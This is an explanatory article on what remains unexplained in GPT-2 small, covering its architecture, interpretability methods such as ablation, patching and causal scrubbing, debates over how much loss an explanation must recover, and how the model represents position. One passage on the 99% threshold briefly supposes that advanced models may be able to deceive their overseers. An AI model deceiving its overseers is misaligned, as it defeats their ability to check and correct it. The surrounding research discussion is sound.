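# What is still unexplained in GPT-2 small

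## The model, its parts and the published lists of open problems

GPT-2 small is a language model with 124 million parameters, which OpenAI released in 2019. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It is the smallest of the four models that Radford, Wu and colleagues presented in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. Far more capable models have since replaced it for practical writing, but it is still a popular subject in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out from a network's weights and internal activity how it produces its outputs. Researchers have studied its internal workings more thoroughly than those of almost any other language model, but large parts of it are still unexplained.

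The model works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries. Radford and colleagues built the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often appear next to each other. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. Radford and colleagues blocked merges between letters and punctuation, because the procedure otherwise wasted entries on "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", but they made an exception for spaces. A word in mid-sentence therefore usually has its leading space inside the token, and "dog" has separate entries with and without the space.

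The model was trained only to predict the next token at every position in a text. Its success is measured by the loss, which is the average, over all positions, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Guessing evenly among 50,257 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Results are often given as perplexity, the exponential of the loss. On WikiText-103, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, Radford and colleagues report a perplexity of 37.5 per word for the smallest model and 17.5 for the largest. The small model's perplexity is roughly what it would get by guessing evenly among 37 or 38 candidates for each word.

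GPT-2 small was trained on WebText, 40 GB of text from about 8 million web documents that people had linked to on Reddit, excluding Wikipedia. OpenAI has not released WebText, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page. Outsiders therefore can't look up how often a phrase appeared in training, which makes it harder to tell whether a prediction comes from memory.

### One forward pass

Suppose the input is "The cat sat on the", which is five tokens. The model looks up each token in the token embedding, a table with one row of 768 numbers for each vocabulary entry. It then adds a row from a second table, the positional embedding, which has one row for each of the 1,024 positions the model can handle. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a 768-number vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds its output to. At this point the vector for the final "the" depends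 only on that token and its position, so it contains no information about "cat" or the other earlier tokens.

Twelve layers follow, L0 to L11, each with an attention part and an MLP part. Each part reads from the residual stream and adds its result back to it. Before each part reads the vector, an operation called LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each number.

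Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, so the vector at the final "the" can contain information about the cat only after attention has run. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists 12 attention heads per layer, or 144 in total, and researchers write L10H7 for layer 10, head 7, counting both from 0. At every position, a head computes three vectors of 64 numbers from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To find how much position *i* should draw on position *j*, the head takes the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at *j* and divides it by 8, the square root of 64. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A mask excludes later positions, so "sat" can draw on "The" and "cat" but not on "on". The head averages the values with these weights, and an output matrix expands the resulting 64 numbers to 768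 so that they can be added to the residual stream.

The MLP part handles each position separately. It has 3,072 neurons per layer. A neuron takes the dot product of the standardised vector with its own 768 input weights, adds a bias, and passes the result through a curve called GELU, which is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The neuron then adds its 768 output weights to the residual stream, multiplied by that activation. In symbols, with **u** for the input weights, **v** for the output weights and *b* and **c** for biases:

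MLP(**x**) = Σₖ GELU(**u**ₖ · **x** + *b*ₖ) **v**ₖ + **c**, with *k* running over the 3,072 neurons.

The output of L11 goes through one last LayerNorm and then the unembedding, which turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry. GPT-2 small reuses the token embedding for this, so the logit of a candidate next token is the dot product of the final vector with that token's row in the embedding table. Another softmax converts the 50,257 logits into probabilities. The model does all this for the five positions in parallel and makes a prediction at each, but only the last prediction is used to continue the sentence.

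Every part of the model adds its output to the residual stream, so the vector that enters the last LayerNorm is exactly the sum of one token embedding, one position embedding, the outputs of 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, and a few constant biases. Much interpretability work relies on this decomposition. The terms are not independent, however, because a late head's output depends on the outputs of all earlier parts.

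### Where the parameters are

*GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, an interactive calculator, puts the total at exactly 124,439,808. The shapes of the matrices give the breakdown.

| Part | Parameters | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding (also the output matrix) | 38,597,376 | 31.0% |
| Positional embedding | 786,432 | 0.6% |
| Attention, 144 heads | 28,348,416 | 22.8% |
| MLP layers, 36,864 neurons | 56,669,184 | 45.5% |
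| LayerNorm, 25 instances | 38,400 | 0.03% |

Other parameter counts for the same model are in circulation. The 2019 paper gives 117 million, which OpenAI later attributed to an error. TransformerLens, a software library used by many researchers in the field, lists GPT-2 small at 80 million, a rough count of the weights outside the two embedding tables (about 85 million).

The MLP layers hold two thirds of those 85 million parameters, and they are the part that researchers understand least. One reason is that the model has 36,864 neurons but only 144 heads, or 256 neurons for every head. A patient person can examine the heads one at a time, but nobody can do that carefully for all the neurons. Each head is larger, with 196,800 parameters to a neuron's 1,537, or about as many as 128 neurons. Heads are also easier to inspect because their attention weights show which earlier tokens they drew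 on, whereas a neuron's activation is a single number. The MLP width of 3,072 has no deeper rationale that might help. It is four times the embedding width, a ratio that Modular's *Step 01*, a tutorial on building the model, traces to what worked well in the first Transformer.

### The basic tools

Most of what researchers know about GPT-2 small comes from a few techniques. The simplest is ablation, in which the experimenter replaces a component's output with zero, its average over many texts, or its value on an unrelated text, and measures how much worse the model performs. The three versions can give different results, and other components sometimes compensate for the missing one, so a small drop in performance doesn't prove that the component was unused in the original model.

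Patching is more selective. It uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The cat sat on the" and "The king sat on the". The experimenter runs the model on both, copies the activation of one component from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second prediction moves towards the first. If it does, the component passes on some of the difference between cat and king. Both methods locate where something happens in the model, but they don't by themselves explain how it happens.

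Direct logit attribution uses the exact sum described above. If the last LayerNorm's divisor is held fixed at its value on the given text, each logit becomes a sum of contributions, one per component. A researcher can then read off how much a certain head raised the score of "mat". The method leaves out a component's indirect effects, which come from changing the inputs of later layers, so it tends to be most informative about the last few layers.

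These three use heads, neurons and layers as the units of analysis, which may be a mistake because many neurons and heads are polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated roles. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find better units. Each is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary with many more entries than the vector has numbers. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page, a public browser for such features, has dictionaries from OpenAI with about 32,000 and 128,000 entries for the attention outputs, which are vectors of 768 numbers. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing, but they have to check case by case whether it does and how much the dictionary misses.

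### Why researchers keep choosing this model

Interpretability researchers use GPT-2 small largely because it is convenient. The weights are free, and at four bytes per parameter they take up about half a gigabyte, so the model runs on an ordinary laptop and an experiment with thousands of ablations is practical. Hugging Face counted about 10 million downloads in one month in 2026, though most of these presumably had nothing to do with interpretability.

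The model is also just good enough to have abilities worth explaining. The LAMBADA benchmark tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when a person would need at least 50 tokens of context to guess it. GPT-2 small gets 46% of these right when a filter removes very common words from the candidates. Toy models with one or two layers are much easier to analyse but have few abilities that anyone would want explained.

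The third reason is that results and tools for the model have accumulated. Once several groups had worked out mechanisms in GPT-2 small, others could check new methods against them. For example, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) tests its method for isolating circuits on four standard tasks in this model. A circuit is the set of components and connections said to carry out a task. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* does something similar with a newer kind of sparse dictionary that spans several layers. Neuronpedia lists six public releases of sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small between December 2023 and July 2024, from OpenAI, Apollo Research and others, so newcomers do not need to train their own.

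Biologists chose the fruit fly for similar reasons, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) asks what the field's fruit fly should be and names GPT-2. The comparison is imperfect because all fruit flies share a body plan, while it is unclear how far a finding about one trained network holds for another. There are already hints that GPT-Neo, a model of the same size, solves one of the best-studied tasks differently. Checking methods against known mechanisms in a single model can also mislead, since a method may do well on the few mechanisms that everyone tests and badly on the rest.

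### The lists of open problems

In December 2022, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda began publishing a series of posts titled *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. After an introduction, each post covers one area, such as toy models, circuits in real language models, training dynamics, image models or reinforcement learning. Nanda wrote the series for people new to the field and graded the problems from A, which would take a beginner with some practice a few days to two weeks, to D, which is an ambitious idea without a worked-out plan.

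Jay Bailey then collected the problems in one table, announced in *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*, so that people could sort them by difficulty and avoid duplicating each other's work. The public tracker has 339 rows in nine categories, and its numbering differs slightly from that of the posts. It has the same title as the later review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

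Only a handful of rows name GPT-2 small, but many others concern it in practice. Some are about behaviour that nobody had traced at the time, such as how the model continues a numbered list, how it turns the initials of "Ringmaster Friendship Union" into RFU, and how it can sometimes produce a real phone number. Others are about components, including why the loss of the first MLP layer ruins the model, how one very regular head works at the level of individual weights, whether certain dimensions of the residual stream are reserved for position, and why there are so many induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. Some components have a known function in one artificial task, and several rows are about what they do the rest of the time. A large group of rows concerns the tools, and the task there is to find cases in which ablation, patching or direct logit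 attribution gives a wrong answer.

The tracker is a weak record of which problems are still open. About a dozen rows have a note of work done or under way, the latest from April 2024, but researchers had to submit these notes themselves, so an empty cell may only mean that nobody reported any work. In July 2024 Nanda added a warning to the opening post that the sequence was fairly out of date and no longer a reliable guide to problems worth working on. The sequence contains nothing about sparse autoencoders, which had become a main line of research by then.

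The review by Sharkey and colleagues is the nearest thing to a successor to Nanda's list. It has 29 authors, including Nanda, and appeared in January 2025, then in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September. It covers the field's methods, applications and place in society rather than small, specific problems like Nanda's, and it has no list of questions about GPT-2 small. Its account of reverse engineering is still relevant to the model. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions, and they find unsolved problems in all three. For instance, they doubt that networks divide naturally into heads, neurons and layers. They also warn against assuming that a model predicts text the way a person would, and point out that a model 1% the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 successor to GPT-2,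 is already better than people at guessing the next token.

Some of Nanda's questions may have stayed open more because few researchers worked on them than because they are difficult. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear more directly on AI safety, and calls on other researchers to do the same.

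## What it means to explain a component

When researchers say they have explained a component of GPT-2 small, they may mean that they have described what it responds to, read a mechanism from its weights, or built a replacement, a simpler calculation that runs in its place while the rest of the model works as before. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, researchers can accurately describe what a neuron responds to without knowing its purpose, or build a replacement that keeps the model working without understanding why it does.

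A neuron that fires on French text, meaning that its activation is high there and near zero elsewhere, is a good test case. Nanda and collaborators had found such neurons in other small language models. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a written dialogue on the forum LessWrong, the participants disagree about how much that discovery explains. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, are sceptical, Neel Nanda defends the field, and Oliver Habryka of LessWrong moderates.

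### Description, mechanism and replacement

To describe the neuron, a researcher runs the model on a lot of text and notes where the neuron fires, but it is easy to get the description slightly wrong. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) mentions a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation that it fires on every "stop" scored highly under an automated method, because the score depended mostly on covering the real cases and did little to penalise false alarms. Nanda concedes a similar gap for the French neuron, which the team had studied only on EuroParl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. They had not tried very hard to establish that it fires only on French.

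Even a perfect description of this kind leaves out what the neuron does. It might raise the scores of French words, lower those of English ones, or, as Shlegeris suggests, do something inexplicable that happens to be needed only in French text. Greenblatt adds that a model may have many neurons that look roughly like French neurons, and they can't all do the same thing. If we predicted the neuron's activation from the language of the text, the difference between the predicted and true values would probably still contain much of what the model uses. Sharkey and colleagues likewise distinguish what activates a component from its effects on the rest of the network.

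The weights partly show those effects. The dot product of neuron *k*'s output weights **v**ₖ with each row of the token embedding shows roughly which next tokens the neuron directly promotes. High values for "le" and "des" would suggest that it promotes French continuations. But later layers also take **v**ₖ as input and may transform it into something else. A calculation from weights usually covers only one of many paths through the model, so it can be correct about that path and still miss most of what the component does. Nanda makes this point about early work on induction heads, which showed that one term in the multiplied-out matrices performs induction, but not that the heads do nothing else.

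A researcher might replace the French neuron's activation at each position using the rule "4 if the text is French, otherwise 0", then measure how much worse the model predicts. This is a stricter test than looking at examples, but it only tests whether the rule captures the neuron's activations. The substituted activation still passes through the neuron's real output weights, so the model could predict well even if nobody knew what those weights do.

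Researchers can also reproduce a model's behavior without understanding it. Shlegeris argues, and Nanda agrees, that finding a small set of heads that suffices for a task doesn't explain it, because someone still has to say what those heads compute. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder's output can replace the real activations, but its features might mean nothing to a person. Gao and colleagues therefore tested explanations of the features by running them in GPT-2 small. For each feature, they took passages that activated it, cut each one down to the shortest ending that still activated it, and tested which of the remaining tokens could be swapped for any other. This gave them a set of readable text patterns for each feature. They then predicted the features from the patterns alone, rebuilt the residual stream at layer 8 from those predictions, and ran the rest of the model on it. The patterns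 did better than an explanation that covered only bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens. That is a weak baseline, but few experiments on the model test a human-readable account of a whole layer in this way.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) describes the aim of mechanistic interpretability as finding intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify a model's low-level details. A description of a component is usually intelligible and a replacement for it can be faithful, but it is hard to find an explanation that is both.

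### Loss recovered

The usual way to score a replacement is the share of the component's contribution that it preserves:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with the explanation) / (ablated loss − intact loss)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intact model has a loss of 3.10 nats. Replacing a component's output with its mean raises the loss to 3.30, and replacing it with the explanation's prediction raises it to 3.15. The explanation then recovers 0.15 of the 0.20 nats, or 75%. If the baseline instead sets the output to zero, and this raises the loss to 3.60, the same explanation recovers 0.45 of the 0.50 nats, or 90%. The explanation has not improved, and the model using it still has a perplexity about 5% higher than the intact model.

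The formula has other weaknesses. If ablating a component barely changes the loss, the denominator is close to zero and the percentage means little. The score can also be negative or exceed 100%, for example if the explanation leaves out something that was hurting predictions. Because the loss is an average, an explanation that makes some predictions better and others worse can score well while reproducing the model badly. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) reduces this last problem by comparing the altered model's predictions with the intact model's, instead of with the true next token.

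### Why the choice of ablation matters

All the common ablations can put the model into states it rarely or never reached in training. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) notes, citing earlier work, that zero is an arbitrary value. If a component always adds roughly the same large vector, later layers may depend on that vector, and zero ablation removes it along with any information the component carries about the text.

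Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a component's output but may insert a value that never occurs. If the French neuron has an activation of 4 on French and 0 on everything else, and a tenth of the text is French, mean ablation sets its activation to 0.4. Removing the variation can also change the size of the residual stream, and therefore the divisor that LayerNorm applies to everything in it.

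Resample ablation takes the replacement value from another text, so each value is realistic on its own but may not fit the model's other activations. For example, the French neuron could be set to 4 on an English sentence while every other component processes the text as English.

The texts that supply the mean or the resampled values also affect what an ablation removes. Miller and colleagues point out that mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across those texts. If all the texts are French, both methods keep the information that the text is French, and the French neuron may look useless. No two of the seven earlier circuit studies they surveyed used the same procedure. For example, some ablated whole components and others ablated single connections. They found that small changes of this kind often shift the scores of published circuits considerably, including those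 of the best-studied circuit in GPT-2 small.

Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage from ablating a component. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the inserted value, which may make the model treat the text as a different one or combine contradictory signals. To minimize spoofing, they search for the constant value that hurts predictions least. Zero, mean and resample ablation delete the same information as this constant, so any extra damage they cause must come from spoofing.

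The comparison covered the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using sentences where the model has to supply the right one of two names. For the median component, the optimal constant raised the loss 33.0% as much as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. If the invented component above followed the median, its optimally ablated loss would be about 3.17, and the explanation that scored 75% and 90% would score only about 24%. These figures come from one artificial task and the ratios may be different on ordinary text, but a percentage of loss recovered means little unless the baseline is stated.

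### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) extends resampling from single components to whole hypotheses. The researcher first draws the hypothesis as a diagram showing which parts of the model compute which intermediate results. In one of the paper's examples, the input contains three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B does the same for the second, part D combines the two answers with "or", and part C is irrelevant.

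The hypothesis implies that swapping certain activations between inputs should do no harm. For the input (5, 6, 7), the tester can take A's activation from (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both. C's activation can come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes all the permitted swaps at once, choosing a random suitable input each time. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should hardly change.

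One could test the claim that the French neuron matters only through whether the text is French. The test would replace the neuron's activation on each French text with its activation on another random French text, and do the same among non-French texts. If the loss rose, the exact activation must have carried other information that the model used. Unlike the rule with the value 4, this test doesn't require guessing what the activation should be.

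Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Two partial accounts recovered 88% and 84% of its performance, but an account combining them recovered only 72%. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, which give it more chances to fail, so the more informative explanation can score lower. In a two-layer language model, a simple account of induction recovered 35%.

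The method can also pass a wrong hypothesis. It can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. If every French passage had accents and no other passage did, a detector of French would look the same as a detector of accented letters. A hypothesis may also score too well because it leaves out components that inhibit a useful mechanism. The procedure can also be very slow, since the number of paths through a large diagram can grow exponentially.

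A few months after publication, one of its creators wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew what "loss explained" means. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but the scores were more like 20% and 50%, which could mean anything from a nearly adequate explanation to a useless one. In a later comment, Shlegeris called the negative results the work's core contribution and said that they had led the team to abandon interpretability.

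### How much has to be explained

In the 2023 dialogue, Greenblatt suggests about 99% as the threshold for large models, on what he calls "napkin math". The argument, which he and Shlegeris develop together, runs roughly as follows:

1. Much of the loss on ordinary text depends on simple regularities such as common words and basic syntax, which weak models already capture. Measured from a mean-ablated baseline, GPT-2 small is most of the way to GPT-4, OpenAI's much larger model of 2023.
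2. Stronger models therefore differ by only a small share of the total. Greenblatt estimates that an account of GPT-4 that recovers less than about 98% of its advantage over single-word or word-pair statistics performs no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5.
3. The abilities that matter most for safety, such as deceiving overseers, are likely to be ones that the weaker model lacks.
4. An account that recovers 90% might therefore cover only what the weaker model also does, and the percentage alone can't show otherwise.
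5. To be confident from the percentage that an account includes the important abilities, researchers need about 99%.

Greenblatt claims less than the slogan "explain 99%" suggests. Greenblatt grants that an account with a lower score might include abilities specific to GPT-4, and says only that the metric can't be used to confirm it. Other evidence about which abilities an account covers would weaken the case for the threshold. The argument also concerns whole models and a safety purpose that doesn't apply to GPT-2 small. But the arithmetic still applies, because a high percentage for GPT-2 small could come mostly from regularities that a table of word pairs would capture.

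Nanda calls the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but doesn't accept the threshold, because explaining an important part of a behaviour, or even its gist, may be useful. Nanda also doubts that GPT-4 is slightly better everywhere, and thinks much of the safety-relevant difference lies in a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, which researchers could study directly. Later in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the participants consider a similar case where GPT-4 solves 50% of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20%. An explanation that could solve up to 40% would be impressive, but the sceptics expect this to be about as hard as reaching 98% on web text, because so many parts of the model contribute.

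Nanda's other reply is that some of the missing loss may come from clumsy ablation. Swapping in an explanation can disturb LayerNorm's scale or disrupt heads that normally cancel each other, even if the explanation has the main mechanism right. Shlegeris sees no reason to assume this when the explanation could be wrong. Li and Janson's results partly support Nanda, since spoofing causes most of the damage in ordinary ablations of GPT-2 small on their task. But they didn't measure how much of an explanation's missing loss comes from spoofing, and spoofing in the baseline instead makes explanations look better. Greenblatt is open in principle to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation. That might separate the two possibilities, but it could also hide real errors.

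Nanda's best example of a component explained on ordinary text was head L10H7 of GPT-2 small, with 77% recovered under a loose account and 30–40% under a stricter one. Shlegeris didn't consider the explanation complete. Commenters disagreed about why scores stay so far below 99%. Rohin Shah guessed that models are messy at that level of precision, while johnswentworth blamed primitive methods. Nanda did accept that an attempt to prove a model safe by listing all its features would need to meet a much higher standard, around 99.9%.

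### Quality as training compute

Greenblatt's preferred measure is the computing power it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the model run with the explanation in place. The researcher estimates this from a curve fitted to models of increasing size, without using the ablated baseline.

Gao and colleagues scored an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 in both ways. Measured against zero ablation, it recovered 98.2% of the loss. But GPT-4 with the autoencoder's output inserted performed only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The two figures differ so much because the last small improvements in loss take by far the most training compute.

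The invented component shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose that loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05, so that ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. An increase from 3.10 to 3.15 nats is then equivalent to training the model with about 27% less compute, even though the explanation of this single component recovered 75% or 90% by the usual formula.

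The measure has drawbacks. Two models with equal loss can have different abilities, and the number doesn't show whether a person understands the explanation. The measure also requires a series of comparable models. WebText is not public, so getting an exact figure for GPT-2 small would require training new ones on substitute data. A rougher test uses GPT-2 medium, the next size up. One of the sceptics in the dialogue would be very impressed by explanations that, if applied to every component of GPT-2 medium, left it performing as well as GPT-2 small.

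## How the model represents and uses position

The model needs some information about position because the attention calculation ignores word order. Without either the positional embedding table or the mask that hides later tokens, a head at the last word of "The cat sat on the" would get the same result if the earlier words came in any other order. The model learned all the numbers in the table during training, so nothing in the design forced neighbouring positions to have similar vectors.

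Researchers have described GPT-2 small's position embedding table well, but they know much less about how later layers use it. Some of the attention heads that depend most on word order seem to get their information about order from something other than the table.

### The shape of the table

Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, fitted a linear regression to predict a position from its vector. Its average error was 1.03 positions over the first 512 positions of GPT-2's table, compared with 34 for BERT, which reads text in both directions. A classifier given two of GPT-2's position vectors got their order wrong only 1.56% of the time. Wang and Chen also noticed that the similarity between position vectors rises and falls periodically with distance.

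The position vectors trace out a helix, which explains the periodic pattern. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found this shape using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The helix appears in the top three directions, which account for about 90% of the variance. The first position, whose special vector helps to produce the attention sink, lies off the curve. So does the last one, for reasons Yedidia doesn't know. The first hundred or so positions are also spaced further apart and stray from the directions that the others share.

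Eight of nine GPT-2 models have a clear helix, including five that Stanford trained independently, so the shape isn't an accident of one training run. The exception is GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's largest, whose curve is only vaguely helical. The Stanford curves are shakier and have more loops.

GPT-2 small adds token and position embeddings together, which could easily have mixed up a token's identity with its position. A blog post by Simon shows how the model avoids this. About 30 directions capture the positional table very well, and they largely coincide with the directions that the token embeddings use least. The main positional directions are also concentrated on about 40 of the 768 coordinates. This partly answers a question on Nanda's list about whether certain dimensions of the residual stream are reserved for position. Simon can't explain this concentration, or why the positional directions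 still overlap slightly with the directions that token embeddings use most. The query and key weights of L0 are sensitive to the top positional directions, while the input weights of the first MLP layer mostly ignore them.

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, looked for the same separation in later layers. They averaged the residual stream at each position over 6,400 texts to isolate what the position contributes, then compared these averages with the average vector of each text. The cosine between the two was only about 0.04 to 0.05. The positional averages follow a smooth, often spiral curve with 11 or 12 significant directions. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) also reports a helix in the intermediate layers. According to Song and Zhong, the curve isn't just the original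 table carried along, because the residual stream grows more than 100-fold and its vectors before and after L0 are nearly at right angles.

### Why a helix?

Yedidia left open why the position embeddings form a helix, and several readers suggested answers in the comments. One noted that heads often need to look back a fixed number of tokens. On a helix, a step back is the same rotation and shift everywhere along the curve, so a single matrix can perform it for all positions. A straight line has this property too, so another reader brought in LayerNorm, which rescales every vector and so destroys much of the information stored in its length. If 1,024 points must keep their distance from each other without moving far from the origin, the curve has to coil up. A slight preference for small parameters during training might have the same effect. Nobody in the discussion tested these ideas, although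 one could train small models without LayerNorm and see what shape their position embeddings take.

Song and Zhong have a theorem and some experiments. They start from smoothness, meaning that the similarity between two positions changes gradually as either one moves. Let **G** be the matrix of cosine similarities between all *T* position vectors. The theorem limits how far **G** can be from a matrix built out of the *k* slowest cosine waves:

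(1/*T*) ‖**G** − **F**ₖ**B**(**F**ₖ**B**)ᵀ‖ ≤ 6/(8*k*)ᵐ · max |Δᵐ**G**|

Here **F**ₖ contains the waves, **B** mixes them, and Δᵐ**G** measures how abruptly the similarities change. Δᵐ**G** is the *m*-th differences along both rows and columns, taken after a reflection that removes edge effects. If the similarities are smooth, the right-hand side shrinks quickly as *k* grows, and a few slow waves are enough. In GPT-2 the ten lowest frequencies account for 99.7% of the pattern. A curve made of a few slow waves stays in a few dimensions and bends gently, as the helix does.

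The theorem doesn't explain why training produces smoothness, and a simple arc would also satisfy it. Song and Zhong think smoothness comes from language data, because smoothness makes it easy for heads to attend to nearby words. They found that in more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the purely positional part of the attention score peaks at the current position for over 80% of positions. They also trained a four-layer transformer on addition problems, as a case where smoothness may be lacking. This suggests that the training data affect smoothness, but the model is tiny and the experiment doesn't test the ideas about LayerNorm.

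### Finding the previous token

Some heads attend mostly to the previous token. In an exercise from Transformer Circuits, an online publication on interpretability, the reader builds such a head by hand. In the exercise, two directions of the positional embedding hold cos(α*n*) and sin(α*n*) for position *n*.

1. The query at position *i* rotates this pair back by the angle α, which gives (cos α(*i*−1), sin α(*i*−1)).
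2. The key at position *j* leaves the pair as it is, (cos α*j*, sin α*j*).
3. Their dot product is cos α(*i*−1−*j*), which reaches its maximum of 1 at *j* = *i*−1.
4. Large weights multiply the score, so that the softmax puts nearly all the attention there. Pairs with other frequencies stop the head from confusing positions that are a full turn apart.

With a slow wave, such as one that takes 1,000 positions to complete a turn, the correct position scores only 0.00002 higher than its neighbours. To give it 100 times as much attention as a neighbour, the head would have to multiply the scores by about 230,000. GPT-2's table consists mainly of slow waves, so this method would be impractical on its own.

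The early previous-token heads, such as L2H2 and L3H3, seem to use a different method. Their queries point along the curve instead of towards a point on it. The score then behaves like sin α(*j*−*i*), which rises steadily towards later positions by about 0.006 per step, 300 times more than with the other method. The mask removes everything after *i*, which would leave the current token with the highest score. But these heads also give a lower score to any token that matches the current one, including the current token itself, so the previous token scores highest. Both effects appear in the raw attention scores of L2H2. The method should fail when the same word occurs twice in a row, and previous-token attention does falter there.

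This account comes from attention scores on a small number of prompts, and nobody has derived it from the weights. The heads are also imprecise. L3H3 puts about twice as much attention on the previous token as on all other tokens together. By a very loose standard, 69 of the model's 144 heads count as previous-token heads, since they give the previous token more attention on average than the token at any other distance.

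### L4H11

L4H11 is far sharper, with about 100 times more attention on the previous token than on everything else. Nanda's list includes explaining this head in terms of its parameters, a problem he rated B because such a regular pattern looked tractable.

An experiment suggests that L4H11 does not use the positional table to find the previous token. When the table's rows are averaged in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions share the same vector, the head still finds the previous token almost perfectly, and the model still copies a repeated word with over 99% confidence. The exact position must therefore be available from another source, most likely the causal mask. If a head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens the mask allows, the first token gets a tenth of the attention at the tenth token and a hundredth at the hundredth. The head's output therefore depends on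 position even if the head does not use the table.

To see what early layers add, researchers can run the model on 1,024 copies of a single token, so that any variation in the residual stream comes from position. The residual stream then forms a second helix, which lies in nearly the same three main directions as the original but follows a different path through them. Averaging this second helix in groups of ten just before L2H2 ruins that head's pattern, but doing the same just before L4H11 causes little damage. Blocking attention to the preceding token in L0 to L3 disrupts L4H11, so L4H11 seems to combine the signals of earlier, fuzzier heads, including L1H0, L2H2 and L3H3.

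Some of the later copying depends on L4H11. In a prompt with repeated text, redirecting this head's attention can make the model copy the wrong word, but only if the experimenter also doubles the head's output. Without the doubling, the fuzzier heads apparently supply enough of the same information to prevent the error. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that on altered versions of a name-completion task, L4H11 acts almost identically in the full model and in an isolated circuit.

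For the weights themselves, the closest work concerns L0. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, used the fact that the input to this layer is just a token embedding **e** plus a position embedding **p**. With **W** for a head's combined query and key matrix, **b** for a vector that comes from the query bias, and σ for the LayerNorm divisor, the attention score splits exactly into six terms:

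*s*ᵢⱼ = (**e**ᵢ**We**ⱼ + **p**ᵢ**Wp**ⱼ + **p**ᵢ**We**ⱼ + **e**ᵢ**Wp**ⱼ) / (σᵢσⱼ) + (**b**·**e**ⱼ + **b**·**p**ⱼ) / σⱼ

Kamoda and colleagues showed, without running the model on any text, that the position embeddings have a linear part and a wave-like part, which together favour nearby tokens whatever the text is. But this preference is much weaker than picking out exactly one nearby token. At L4H11, the same expansion would also have to include the outputs of 48 earlier heads and four MLP layers, most of which depend on the text. Nobody appears to have published such an expansion. L4H11 has an accurate description and a plausible account of its inputs, but its weights are still unexplained.

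### Heads that write position again

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, searched for heads whose output differs from what their average attention between token types would predict. Five early heads ranked near the top, and they write almost nothing but position. A smooth function of position explained 90–99% of the variance that remained after subtracting each head's average output for the current token.

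| Head | Where its attention goes | Fit between position and attention to the first token (R²) | Share of its positional output in the table's own directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1H2 | Mostly the previous token | – | 5.0% |
| L1H3 | First token | 0.996 | 2.3% |
| L1H8 | First token | 0.935 | 0.2% |
| L1H10 | Tokens at many distances | – | 7.1% |
| L2H7 | First token | 0.911 | 18.8% |

A head can get information about the current token's position by attending to the first token. The first token's value vector is constant, so it carries no information about the current position, but the amount of attention it receives changes smoothly with that position because the query contains the positional embedding. The head therefore adds a fixed vector in an amount that depends on the position. This amount falls as the text goes on in L1H3 and L1H8, and rises in L2H7.

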